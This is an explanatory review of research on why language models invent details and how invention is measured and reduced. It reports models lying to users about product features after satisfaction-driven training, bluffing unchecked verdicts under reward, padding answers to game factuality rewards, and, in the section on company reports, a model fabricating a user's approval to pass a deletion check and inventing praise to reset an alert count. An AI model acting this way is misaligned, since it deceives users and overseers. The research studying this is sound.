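A later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tests whether this kind of scoring discourages developers from fixing the problem. Four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered each SimpleQA question twice and abstained if their two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy, which fell from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the fix. When the questions stated how errors and abstentions would be scored, checking for consistency improved every model's score.

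Even when the stated scoring was equivalent to a penalty of 3 points per error, all four models without the consistency check guessed so often that they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. The models may have had a habit of answering or overestimated their chance of being right, but unclear instructions can't explain the guessing.

The scoring argument is convincing for questions that have an answer key. It is weaker on how much test scores affect training, which Kalai and colleagues infer from the way developers choose data and models. It also doesn't explain details that nobody asked for, because a grader with an answer key gives no extra points for them. Guessing raises test scores because some guesses are right, but an invented detail in a letter could be rewarded because the reader never finds out that it is wrong.

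### Product features that nobody listed

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured claims that the user couldn't check. They use "bullshit" as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt did, for speech that is indifferent to the truth. In their test, a model acts as a shopping assistant for someone who wants a particular feature, such as 5G support in a phone. The user can see only the prices, but the assistant also has a table of product features. For the cheapest product, the researchers listed the feature as present, listed it as absent or left the entry blank.

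They gave 1,200 shopping scenarios in each of these three versions to models before and after training on human feedback aimed at immediate user satisfaction. Another model judged what the assistant had claimed. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

| What the assistant's table contained | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed the feature after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
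| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

When the table was blank, a claim that the feature was present counted as an embellishment. In these cases, the share of the model's responses that described the feature as unknown fell from 62% before training to 10% afterwards.

When a product lacked the feature, the assistant still claimed the product had it in two-thirds of cases. The correct answer was in its context, so it had no gap to fill. Losing track of the source doesn't explain this well either. Liang and colleagues also asked the models, in a multiple-choice format, how likely the claims were to be true. After training, the models asserted features much more often, even when they rated those claims as unlikely. The researchers conclude that the training made the model less committed to reporting the truth rather than more confused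 about it.

This is strong evidence that rewarding a model for pleasing users can cause it to invent details, but much weaker evidence about ordinary assistants. The training rewarded immediate satisfaction, the users couldn't check the product, and the researchers chose the cheapest item because an honest answer about it would be especially disappointing. Commercial developers also reward other things, including accuracy.

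### Citations before and after post-training

Naboulsi looked for the same effect in released models that nobody had deliberately corrupted. Naboulsi pre-registered the study by publishing the predictions and planned analysis before collecting any answers. The 900 questions cover US federal court cases, scientific papers and medical research. One third are about well-known works, one third about real works that few people cite, and one third about works that don't exist.

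Twelve open models answered every question. They came from three families, two built on Llama 3.1 and one on OLMo 2. Each family included four versions, saved after pretraining, after training on example answers, after preference training, and at final release. Software looked up the citations in databases of papers and court cases, and an AI judge with web search reviewed the ones the software couldn't confirm.

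On questions about obscure works, the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation rose from 4.8% after pretraining to 56.7% in the final models. Fabrication also rose steeply on the other questions.

Part of this increase occurs because models rarely cite anything before post-training. The pretrained OLMo 2 included a citation in only 5% of its answers, compared with 76% for the final version. A model that doesn't cite can't invent a citation, so the 4.8% doesn't show that the pretrained model cites more accurately.

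The timing is a bigger problem for the incentive argument, because most of the increase had already happened by the end of training on example answers, before any preference training. At that point, the odds of fabrication were 10 times as high as after pretraining. After preference training they were 17 times as high as after pretraining, and they stayed there in the final models. Copying may explain much of the early rise. If the example answers cite works that the model doesn't know, it may learn to produce something that looks like a citation, much as unfamiliar examples taught Kang and colleagues' models to guess.

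Preference training may still have added to the problem. In OLMo 2, it raised the average number of citations per answer from 0.76 to 1.33. Rewards could also have had an indirect effect earlier, if preference-trained models wrote some of the example answers.

### Asking for sources

Naboulsi's strongest result comes from asking each model every question both with and without a request for at least two citations. The request raised the fabrication rate from 34% to 74% in the post-trained models. It lowered the rate from 9% to 0.8% in the three original pretrained models, mostly because they stopped citing sources.

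Not all pretrained models show the fall. When Naboulsi added three more models, one of them, the pretrained Qwen2.5 72B, rose from 48% to 72%, much like a post-trained model. Naboulsi doesn't know why. The rise in post-trained models was almost the same with the added models included.

Asking for citations might increase errors simply by making answers longer. To test this, Naboulsi also asked for thorough answers of a similar length without mentioning sources, and the post-trained models fabricated citations in about 45% of them. Length therefore accounts for some of the increase, but asking for sources added another 28 percentage points.

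Some of that difference arises because a single fake citation makes a whole answer count as fabricated in the study, and the request led post-trained models to cite more works. Across fifteen models, the request multiplied the odds of fabrication by a factor 6.8 times as large in post-trained models as in pretrained ones. Adjusting for the number of citations reduced that ratio to 2.3. The adjusted figure isn't a pure measure of the tendency to invent, because citing more works is itself an effect of the request.

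Fabrication rose with post-training about as steeply for obscure works as for well-known ones. This contradicted Naboulsi's main prediction about training, which was that the increase would be largest for obscure works, where a real citation exists but the model is unlikely to know it. With the original twelve models, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. With fifteen models, the chance was 83%, and the measured effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

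This is good evidence against the idea that models invent selectively, on obscure or impossible questions. It is weaker evidence against the incentive argument as a whole. A rater who never checks citations will reward a fake one however hard the question is, so the argument doesn't clearly imply that the increase will depend on the question.

The exact percentages are also less reliable than the differences between them. Naboulsi checked a sample of 150 citations by hand, and nobody else labelled them. Of the citations the system flagged as fabricated, 78% were fabricated, and the system caught 78% of all the fabricated citations in the sample. The AI judge's standards changed partway through the work, although tests found no clear sign that this affected the comparison between training stages.

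Naboulsi concludes that reward is a possible but unproven cause of the fake citations. Post-trained models are better at following instructions, and a model that must supply two sources will invent them if it can't recall any, even if training never rewarded fabrication. The study can't rule out this explanation because it compares models that developers had already trained and doesn't vary the reward.

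### When bluffing pays better than trying

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, changed the reward, although they studied a simpler kind of unsupported claim. Suppose a model has to judge whether a program is correct. If it answers "buggy", it has to give an input that makes the program fail, which software can check, but no test can fully confirm the answer "correct". Training that rewards "correct" without checking therefore also rewards it when the program has a bug that the tests missed.

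Let *b* be the payment for the unchecked answer, *r* the payment for a confirmed bug, and *p* the probability that the model's attempt to demonstrate a bug succeeds. On a buggy program, bluffing always earns *b*, while an honest attempt earns *pr* on average. The training method compares several answers to the same question and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average. Honesty should therefore survive if:

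pr/b > 1

For example, if 70% of attempts succeed and a confirmed bug earns 1 point, an attempt scores 0.7 on average. Training will favour bluffing if an unchecked "correct" scores 0.8, and honest attempts if it scores 0.5.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule with small models on logic puzzles, programs and school maths. No training run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, which they define as at most 20% honest answers. Most runs with a ratio well below 1 did collapse.

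Some runs with a ratio just below 1 recovered because the models got better at finding valid proofs before they stopped trying. To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start. On one set of logic puzzles with a ratio of 0.95, all four runs with the checker recovered to between 68% and 85% honest answers, while every lottery run collapsed. Rewards that start with the same average value can therefore train opposite behaviour, depending on whether anyone checks the work.

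The rule is incomplete because "correct" is the right answer for many programs, and what the model learns from those programs also pushes it towards bluffing on buggy ones. Bottman and Oblomkov add a term, κ, for the strength of this push. Training then moves towards honesty only when pr/b is above roughly 1 + κ. The push fades during training, which explains why some runs became less honest before they improved. Setting the reward for honesty too high causes the opposite error. At a ratio of 3, two code models described about half of the correct programs as buggy.

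They also found that the models kept much of the information they failed to report. In ten collapsed models, a probe trained before the reward was introduced could still distinguish the two kinds of logic puzzle, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99. Its original cut-off no longer worked because the training had shifted the activations.

This is more direct causal evidence than the citation study, because the researchers varied the reward themselves. However, the bluff was only a one-word verdict, the models had at most 3.8 billion parameters, and no human raters were involved. If the same rule applied to citations, a rater who can't tell a real source from a fake one would reward both equally. Then *b* equals *r*, and the ratio is *p*, the chance that the model can recall a real source. Inventing a source would bring a higher reward than admitting failure unless the model could always recall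 a real one.

The maths test shows that a penalty for wrong answers can be too large. "I don't know" was the unchecked answer in that test, and it always earned the same score. The model initially solved about 70% of the problems, so the threshold under the rule was a penalty of about 2.3 points per error. The model kept answering when the penalty was about 3, but when it was about 9, the model eventually answered "I don't know" to nearly every problem, including many it could have solved.

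### Shameless guesses or obedience?

*Worth Reading* (2026), a short post about an article by the blogger Scott Alexander, reports that he prefers "shameless guesses" to "hallucinations" because training rewards correct answers and doesn't penalise wrong ones. If he is right, the model has learned that answering can earn a reward. Alternatively, it may have learned to do what users ask, and invents details when it can't comply otherwise.

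Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten objected to the claim that models guess because wrong guesses go unpenalised. They pointed out that pretraining does penalise wrong predictions, because they increase the loss. The claim therefore fits right-or-wrong rewards in post-training much better than it fits pretraining.

The other objection is that a model may be unable to detect when it is guessing. Naboulsi found that a probe trained on the activations of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, one of the post-trained Llama models, could distinguish fabricated citations from real ones on new questions, with an AUROC of 0.89. A probe trained to detect falsehoods in general did no better than chance. The model therefore has information that could separate fabricated citations from real ones, but this doesn't show that it uses that information or detects that its answer is a guess.

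Instruction-following explains much of what models do when users or developers ask for detail. Sun and colleagues told their models to be "specific and personalized", and Usman's forms required an answer. In Naboulsi's study, telling the models that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation cut the share of answers with any citation from 68% to 32%. A model that follows instructions should respond to requests for caution as well as requests for detail.

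The user's request can't explain why the shopping assistants lied, because asking for a phone with 5G isn't asking the assistant to lie about one without it. The reward is a much better explanation there. For citations, the evidence doesn't favour either explanation, because Naboulsi's questions were about particular works, so even the version without further instructions invited a citation.

The two accounts also overlap, because developers reward models for following instructions. What matters is whether training pays for invented detail itself, or whether the detail is a side effect of paying for obedience. Naboulsi argues that separating them requires changing the reward during training. One way to do this would be to take a model that has learned only from example answers and train three copies on the same number of tasks:

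- One earns more for each citation or specific detail, and nobody checks whether it is real.
- One earns more only for details that a checker can confirm.
- One earns more for following instructions that have nothing to do with facts, such as writing in French or using short paragraphs.

If unchecked rewards cause the problem, the first copy should invent much more than the other two. If learning to follow instructions causes it, the copy trained on French and short paragraphs should also invent more when someone asks for sources. The test should include requests that don't ask for detail, like the one for Ana's note. A reward for vivid writing could still lead a model to add a piano there, but training it to follow instructions is unlikely to.

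## How can invented detail be measured?

Any experiment on what causes invented detail needs a way to count it. The following procedure gives each claim two labels, one for where it came from and one for whether it is true.

1. **Collect the supplied material.** This includes the developer's instructions and every tool result, but not the model's earlier drafts.
2. **Split the answer into atomic claims.** "Priya Shah, 34, won in 17:40" contains three: that she won, her time and her age. Leave out vague praise, open guesses and anything the user asked the model to make up.
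3. **Label the origin of each claim without checking its truth.** A claim is *supplied* if someone can point to the words that support it, and *inferred* if nearly any reader of the same material would conclude it. It is *recalled* if it concerns the public world and the model also gives it in a fresh conversation, under several wordings. Everything else is *invented*.
4. **Check the truth.** Someone who hasn't seen the origin labels marks each claim true, false or impossible to settle.
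5. **Repeat step 3 on a sample with a second person** and compare the labels.

The "recalled" label is the least certain, because a model that always makes the same guess would also pass the test.

### Twenty claims about a charity run

Suppose the organiser of a charity run asks a language model for a short newsletter report. In her notes, she writes that 212 people ran 5 km on Sunday in Roundhay Park, Leeds, in aid of a hospice that opened in 1986. She also writes that Priya Shah won in 17 minutes 40 seconds and that volunteers staffed a water station. The model's report contains 20 claims.

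| Origin | Claims | True | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied | The ten facts in the notes | 9 | 1 (the hospice opened in 1987) |
| Inferred | Shah beat 211 others; she averaged about 3:32 per kilometre; volunteers handed out water | 2 | 1 (runners helped themselves to water) |
| Recalled | Leeds is in Yorkshire; the park has a lake | 2 | 0 |
| Invented | It was sunny; the race began at 10 a.m.; it raised £4,180; the oldest runner was 74; one runner called the day "unforgettable" | 2 (the weather and the start time) | 3 |

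Five of the 20 claims are false and five are invented, so both rates are 25%, but only three claims are both false and invented. A fact-checker would count the organiser's mistake about the hospice against the model, but would accept the sunshine and the start time, which the model invented but which happened to be true.

The invention rate also depends on the denominator. The five inventions are 25% of all the claims, but 50% of the claims that go beyond the notes. The rate per answer is 100%, because the only answer contains at least one invention. If the organiser had supplied ten more facts and the model had repeated them all, the rate per claim would have fallen to 17%, even though the newsletter would still contain the same five inventions.

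A low rate per claim can still affect most long answers. If each claim has a probability *r* of being invented, independently of the others, the chance that an answer with *n* claims contains at least one invention is:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If 3% of claims are invented and an answer contains 30 claims, the chance that it contains at least one invention is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60%, assuming inventions are independent. They may not be, since inventing a piano makes a model more likely to invent a staircase too. The same 3% could affect as few as 3% of answers, if every claim in those answers were invented, or as many as 90%, if no answer contained more than one invention. Anyone publishing a rate should therefore give it both per claim and per answer, along with the typical number of claims per answer.

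OpenAI's figures for an older model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, show how much the error rate per claim can differ from the error rate per answer. *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%*, a news item on the model's system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model), reports that about 0.8% of the model's claims were incorrect, but 5.8% of its answers contained at least one major error. An AI grader with web access checked the claims, so both figures measure factual error rather than invention.

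### What each kind of test misses

Automatic claim checking became common with FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. Software splits a long answer into individual claims, retrieves reference text for each one and calculates the share that the text supports. *ReFACT* (Wang, Preiß and colleagues, 2025) describes successors such as FAVABench and HALoGEN, which also sort errors into types. Zhao and colleagues checked GPT-4o's biographies in a similar way. These methods work for public facts. With an encyclopedia as its reference, a checker would accept the lake in Roundhay Park but find no support for the invented £4,180 or for the winner's name, which the organiser supplied.

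A checker can instead compare the text with the supplied material. Many do this with an *entailment* model, a classifier trained to predict whether one text implies another. It should reject the £4,180, but it may also reject the lake and the volunteers handing out water, because the notes don't strictly imply either. Someone still has to separate recall and reasonable inference from invention.

Another option is to give the model a task whose answer has been deliberately left out. Sun and colleagues' three-fact profiles, Usman's posts without replies and Asadi and colleagues' missing images all work this way. The researchers know in advance that any definite answer about the missing part is unsupported, which makes scoring much easier. However, these tests only count inventions in the gaps the researchers planned. A test that withholds the amount raised would catch the invented £4,180 but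 miss the invented 74-year-old runner.

Researchers can also remove or change a source and see whether the answer changes. Suppose the model mentions water in all 20 reports it writes from the full notes, and in 8 of 20 when the organiser leaves out the water station. The sentence about water looks faithful in the first 20 reports, but the model would often have included it without that detail in the notes. Swapping a detail gives a clearer result. If the notes give Shah's time as 18:25 instead of 17:40, the report should say 18:25.

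Swaps work best with private details. If someone changes a well-known fact, such as the city a park is in, a model may ignore the notes because it has already learned the right answer. Removal is limited because it changes the task. Models that Asadi and colleagues tested kept most of their accuracy on image questions without the images, but this doesn't prove that they ignored the images when they had them. Neither method can trace the £4,180 to a source, because there is nothing to swap or remove.

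### How far to trust the judge

Most large tests use a model as the judge, and even a fairly accurate judge can badly mismeasure something rare. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, cites a balanced accuracy of 74% to 77% for one document checker from 2024. Balanced accuracy is the average of a checker's accuracy on supported and unsupported text. Suppose a checker is right about 75% of each kind, and 3% of claims are really invented. It will flag 75% of the inventions and 25% of everything else:

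0.75 × 0.03 + 0.25 × 0.97 = 0.265

The measured invention rate is then 26.5%, almost nine times the true one. If *m* is the measured rate, *h* the share of inventions the judge catches and *f* the share of other claims it wrongly flags, the true rate is:

r = (m − f)/(h − f)

This gives 3% again, but only if the researchers know *f* very precisely. If they estimated it at 24% instead of 25%, they would calculate a rate of 4.9%.

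To estimate *h* and *f*, researchers compare the judge with people, who also disagree. Wang and colleagues took answers from a science forum on Reddit, had a model plant an error in each, and asked people whether the result was plausible, false and correctly marked. Pairs of annotators agreed 72.6% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, which *Cohen's kappa* corrects for:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

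Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. About 58% of the examples in the final batch passed this check. If each annotator accepted that share, two people deciding at random would agree 51% of the time, and kappa would be about 0.44, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. That is only moderate agreement, even for judging whether a claim is wrong in a subject with settled answers. Labeling origin can be harder still, as it was for the raters of Renze's memoir, who had to choose among four verdicts.

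A judge can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Wang and colleagues asked nine models to say whether each science answer contained an error and, in a separate task, to mark the error. GPT-4o's verdicts were right 67% of the time, against 50% for guessing, but it located a replaced term in only 47% of cases. Across the nine models, about 61% of the wrong marks were on words unrelated to the error. All nine models are now old, and they had to rely on what they had learned, which is harder than comparing an answer with a page of notes. The result is still a good reason to measure agreement claim by claim, because otherwise a judge that flags the charity-run report because of the lake would count as agreeing with a person who flags it because of the £4,180.

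When measuring embellishment, a particular concern is that a model used as a judge may treat true additions as supplied. It has probably learned many of the same public facts as the model it is judging, so it may assume the lake was in the notes. Overall agreement can hide this error. In the charity-run report, a judge that labelled both recalled facts "supplied" and got everything else right would still agree with a person on 18 of 20 claims, despite making the mistake that separate labels for origin and truth are meant to prevent.

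A simple test would be to take answers that follow their sources, add details the sources don't contain, and count how often the judge calls those details supplied. Some should be public facts and others merely likely, such as a 10 a.m. start. Sun and colleagues told their judge not to accept a claim just because it was true, but their agreement figures combine all kinds of claim, so they don't show how well that instruction worked.

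### When only a name or number is wrong

Comparing texts by similarity takes less computation than using a judge. A *sentence encoder* turns each text into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and software measures the similarity of two texts by the angle between their embeddings. Training gives texts with related topics and wording similar embeddings, whether or not the texts are true. Marín gives the example of a question about the capital of Australia. "Sydney" and "Canberra" are both Australian cities, so their embeddings should form nearly the same angle with the question's embedding, although only Canberra is the capital.

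Marín predicts from this that embeddings can reveal some inventions but not others. An answer that explains a gene-editing tool in terms of protein folding contains words that a correct answer would not, so its embedding moves away from the correct answer's. The embedding hardly moves when an explanation of a retirement account uses the right vocabulary but gives the wrong tax rate.

To test this, Marín collected 212 questions on subjects such as programming, finance and medicine. A person without expert knowledge answered them from memory and made up whatever they didn't know. Marín then used four encoders to measure which was closer to the question, the made-up answer or a correct one of similar length. The correct answer was closer in 69% to 78% of pairs, where chance is 50%. The rate was 88% for subjects that require explaining how something works, but only 57% for technical subjects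 whose answers follow a standard template. Thank-you notes and newsletter reports also follow templates, so invented details in them are probably hard to detect this way.

The same encoders scored 88% to 97% on HaluEval, an older benchmark for which ChatGPT wrote false answers on request. Marín suspects that detectors do well there because text written to be false carries traces of that instruction. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote false answers to the 212 questions on request, and the encoders did about as well on those (73% to 76%) as on the human ones. The high HaluEval scores may come from something particular to that benchmark. Either way, a high score on HaluEval doesn't mean a detector will work on ordinary answers.

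On TruthfulQA, which pairs true answers with common misconceptions, similarity scored an AUROC of 0.37 and an entailment model scored 0.31. Scores below 0.5 mean that both methods tended to score the misconception higher than the true answer. A classifier trained on the embeddings reached 0.73, but Marín attributes this to style, because the true answers are longer and more cautious.

These experiments compare whole answers that can differ in many words, and one person wrote all the human inventions, so they don't directly test a single wrong name. Wang and colleagues provide closer evidence. They considered scoring corrections with BERTScore, which compares texts by their token embeddings, but it gave more than 0.85 to plausible text that reversed the facts, so they required an exact match instead. For the charity run, similarity to the notes would be even less useful, because a report that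 the run raised £4,180 would describe the same event in nearly the same words as one that gives no amount.

### What AI companies report

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview separates *factual hallucinations*, made-up facts about the world, from *input hallucinations*, in which the model makes things up about its own environment. Anthropic tests for input hallucinations with two sets of 500 prompts. In one, the user asks the model to run code, read a file or query a database, but the model has no tool for doing so. In the other, something is missing from the request, such as an attachment, the text for a template or an earlier conversation that never took place. An honest model should point out what is missing.

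In June 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reported the share of answers without a hallucination for each of four models.

| Model | Missing tool | Missing file, text or conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89% | 92% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85% | 94% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 87% | 82% |

With 500 prompts, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so Mythos 5 did clearly worse than the others when a file or text was missing. Anthropic attributes this to Mythos 5's greater tendency to attempt an answer, which also helped it answer more factual questions correctly. The rates don't show how often models hallucinate in ordinary use, because Anthropic chose prompts on which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had hallucinated.

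Some readers have mistaken these scores for their opposite, hallucination rates. The news article *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, fewer hallucinations* (2026) correctly gives Opus 4.7's scores as 89.5% and 91.8%, but then describes them as hallucination rates of "around 90 percent". It also calls them similar to OpenAI's rates of 5.8% to 10.9%, which come from a different test and measure the share of answers with incorrect information.

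Mythos 5 invented something in 18% of cases when a file or text was missing, but it did much better on a smaller test of missing knowledge. Anthropic asked it for the exact command to run a program that had not appeared in its training, with no way to look it up. The model never gave a confident wrong answer, so it could admit ignorance reliably in this setting.

Anthropic also has one model hold thousands of test conversations with another, while a third scores the transcripts. One of the scores, again called *input hallucination*, covers cases where the tested model invents or seriously misrepresents files, tool results or earlier user messages. Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.1 hallucinates inputs less than earlier models comes from this score. But the third model scores nearly every transcript on every behaviour, including conversations that give the tested model little reason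 to invent an input. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic warns that this makes the absolute scores hard to interpret, and that they are mainly useful for comparing models.

Monitoring real use can find invented details that nobody designed a test for. In one case that Anthropic describes, Claude Fable 5.1 needed a user's explicit approval to delete something, and passed the check with a quotation that the user had never written. In another, it had to count alerts that no human had answered, and it reset the count after claiming that a user with a made-up name had said "well done Claude!" Anthropic found such behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored, a total that includes many completions in which the model had no reason to quote anyone.

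OpenAI's figures are harder to assess. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who said the system card for GPT-6 Astra gave "barely any details" about an internal hallucination benchmark. They said it omitted even the number of test items, which is needed to calculate a margin of error.

OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that fills routine gaps from context and asks the user when the answer could change the outcome. Measuring this behavior would require labeling reasonable inferences separately from inventions, as in the charity-run example, and recording when the model should have asked.

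Anthropic's four system cards therefore report some kinds of invention separately from factual error. The tests for these kinds mostly cover missing or misrepresented inputs, while the other hallucination tests mainly check answers to factual questions. None of them measures how often a model adds unrequested details to a task it can complete with what it has. A model could score 100% on both sets of 500 prompts and still put a piano in Ana's note, because nothing is missing from that request.

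## What reduces invented detail, and what does it cost?

One easy way to stop a model from inventing details is to make it write less. A note that says only "Thank you, Ana" contains no invented details, but the user wanted more. Judging a method therefore requires knowing how much useful content it removes along with the inventions.

It also matters whether the method teaches a model to check that someone supplied a detail or to leave out details it is uncertain about. The second approach would remove many false facts, but it could leave in a likely guess, such as the Saturday in Ana's note.

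### Making a doubtful detail vaguer

In February 2023, Google's chatbot Bard claimed that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. Other telescopes had done so nearly two decades earlier, and without the words "very first" the claim would have been true. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, use this example to introduce *Selective Abstraction*, a method that makes doubtful claims less specific instead of deleting them. It has four stages:

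1. The model writes an answer as usual.
2. It splits the answer into atomic claims.
3. It rates its confidence in each claim. For every claim below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of vaguer versions, ending with no claim at all, and rates those too. Software then picks the most specific version whose confidence is above the threshold.
4. The model combines the chosen versions into a new answer.

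Suppose a biography says that a painter was born on 14 March 1931. The model rates three versions of this claim:

| Version | Confidence | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Born on 14 March 1931 | 30% | 100% |
| Born in 1931 | 60% | 45% |
| Born in the 1930s | 90% | 24% |
| No birth date | n/a | 0% |

The new biography gives the birth year at a threshold of 50%, gives only the decade at 80%, and leaves the birth date out at 95%. People choose how specific to be in much the same way when they are unsure of a memory.

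The last column uses Goren and colleagues' measure of information, which depends on how far a claim narrows down the possibilities. If |E| is the number of people in a database and |E_c| is the number who fit the claim *c*, then:

I(c) = 1 − ln|E_c| / ln|E|

The database they used, Wikidata, lists about 12.4 million people. If 300 of them share the painter's exact birth date, 100,000 share the birth year and a million share the birth decade, the three versions score 0.65, 0.29 and 0.15. The decade therefore keeps about 24% of the information in the full date.

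Goren and colleagues tested the method on five models, using 183 requests for biographies and 76 other factual questions. At each level of information kept, they measured the share of claims that Wikipedia didn't support. Averaged over those levels, this share was 21% lower for biographies and 13% lower for the other questions than when they deleted doubtful claims. The largest improvement was 36%, for GPT-5.2. Compared with a simpler method, in which the model rewrote each doubtful claim once without producing a series, the share was 7% and 8% lower.

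On ten biographies, the extra steps raised the average time per answer from 109 to 281 seconds for gpt-oss-120b and from 8.5 to 80 seconds for gpt-oss-20b. At a threshold of 80%, the share of claims that were unsupported fell from 81% to 64% for the larger model, which kept 76% of its information, and from 92% to 64% for the smaller one, which kept only 36%. The unsupported rates are high partly because any claim that the checker couldn't find in Wikipedia counted as unsupported. Letting the models reason for longer took a similar amount of time but reduced unsupported claims less.

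Vaguer answers can also be less useful. Other AI models compared 100 pairs of answers without being told which method had produced them, and preferred the vaguer one in 58 cases and the original in 21. For GPT-5.2's answers, however, they preferred the original in 12 cases and the vaguer one in three, with five ties. GPT-5.2 made far fewer errors than the other four models, so making its answers vaguer could fix fewer errors and risked losing more accurate detail. The same is probably true of newer models.

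Changing claims separately can also distort the claims that remain. One original answer said that the Ice Bucket Challenge, a charity campaign, raised $115 million in eight weeks and a further $2.8 million later. The revised version dropped the first figure and kept the second, so the campaign appeared to have raised only $2.8 million. Goren and colleagues checked ten biographies for claims that became unclear when other claims were changed, and found only four cases among 114 links between claims.

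All the measured results concern facts about the public world. For Ana's note, the method might turn "on Saturday" into "at the weekend". If the model is 70% confident that the move happened at a weekend, a threshold of 60% would keep the phrase, although nobody supplied it. The confidence rating measures whether a claim is likely to be true, so an embellishment can pass if it is likely enough.

Goren and colleagues also give a few examples without a factual answer, and one of them is closer to invention. When a user asked gpt-oss-120b what social media would look like in 2035, it named several made-up platforms, including EchoPulse. That name was still in the answer at a threshold of 50% but was gone at 80%. At 95%, only one sentence remained, saying that users would meet online and interact with software. The user had asked for the dominant platforms, which partly prompted the names.

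*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) makes claims vaguer until they meet a statistical guarantee of accuracy, but at a high confidence level its rewriting model wrote only that a man was born on a day that isn't a common birthdate. The paper tests the method on trivia, search questions and biographies, so its results concern false facts and not unrequested detail.

In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) let the user choose what share of an answer's claims must be correct. They trained Mistral 7B on answers from which they had removed the least certain claims. When the user required every claim to be correct, 23.6% of the biographies met the requirement after training, compared with none when the requirement was only stated in the prompt. This method, too, makes the model say less about doubtful facts and doesn't track where a detail came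 from.

### Rewarding answers in which a checker finds no error

Post-training can reward detail that nobody checks, so an obvious remedy is to check it. In October 2025, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, proposed a reward with only two values. They call it the *binary retrieval-augmented reward*, and it works as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to the same request.
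2. Software searches a set of web pages saved for that request and retrieves the passages most relevant to each answer.
3. A second model, the verifier, compares the whole answer with these passages.
4. The answer earns 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any.
5. Training makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. A penalty discourages the model from drifting far from its original behaviour.

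If *r* is an answer's reward, the strength of the push in step 5 is:

A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose two of eight answers contain no detected error and get a reward of 1, while the other six get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the two clean answers +1.7 and the other six −0.6. A biography with one detected error therefore scores the same as one with twenty. If all eight contain detected errors, none scores above the average and the model learns nothing from them.

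The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with this reward and compared the reward with two others. One was a model judge's rating of overall quality from 0 to 10. The other was the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved text supports, calculated with VeriScore. The last column shows AlpacaEval, a test in which another model judges how helpful the answers are.

| Reward used in training | Unsupported claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval score |
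|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Quality rating | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| Share of supported claims | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

A model rewarded for the share of its claims that are supported can raise that share without correcting anything, although this reward seems fairer than an all-or-nothing one because it gives credit for partial success. If an answer has eight supported claims and four unsupported ones, its score is 67%. Adding twelve true but irrelevant statements raises the score to 83%, though all four unsupported claims remain. A model can also replace informative claims with trivially true general ones. Chen and colleagues observed both behaviours, which helps explain the large fall in the AlpacaEval score.

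Other graded rewards had similar weaknesses. When the researchers counted only claims that the passages contradicted, the model added correct but less relevant statements. When the verifier gave a rating from 0 to 10, the model learned to write in the style the verifier rated highly. With the binary reward, extra true statements can't make up for an error.

The quality judge had a different fault. It rewarded elaboration more than accuracy. In one example, correcting a factual error in an answer raised the judge's rating by only 0.1. Training on such ratings slightly increased unsupported claims in long answers, in both Qwen3-8B and the smaller Qwen3-4B. This is modest experimental evidence that rewarding impressive answers encourages invention, although the judge was a model rather than a person.

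The binary reward can also favor short answers, because they have fewer chances to be wrong. With a weak penalty for drifting from the original model, training produced very short, uninformative answers. Tripling the penalty prevented this, but the researchers used the weaker setting in their main training of Qwen3-8B, so the right strength may depend on the model.

In that main run, the average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model removed about three quarters of its other claims. On short questions about little-known subjects, it said "I don't know" 55% of the time, and its correct answers fell only from about 20% to 18% of all questions. When it had to guess, it did as well as before, so it hadn't lost the facts.

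Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) found less benefit in a later comparison, *Only Say What You Know*. They trained several models with the binary reward and scored them on a combination of accuracy and the number of correct claims. Across five tests, the score rose from 61.5 to 68.1 for Llama 3.1 8B, but hardly changed for Qwen3-8B (65.6 to 65.8) and fell slightly for Qwen3-4B. On biographies by Qwen3-8B, it went from 39.9 to 40.1. If the model had dropped most of its false claims and kept its correct ones, the score should have risen sharply, so this training apparently didn't reproduce the original effect. Differences in training data or settings may explain this.

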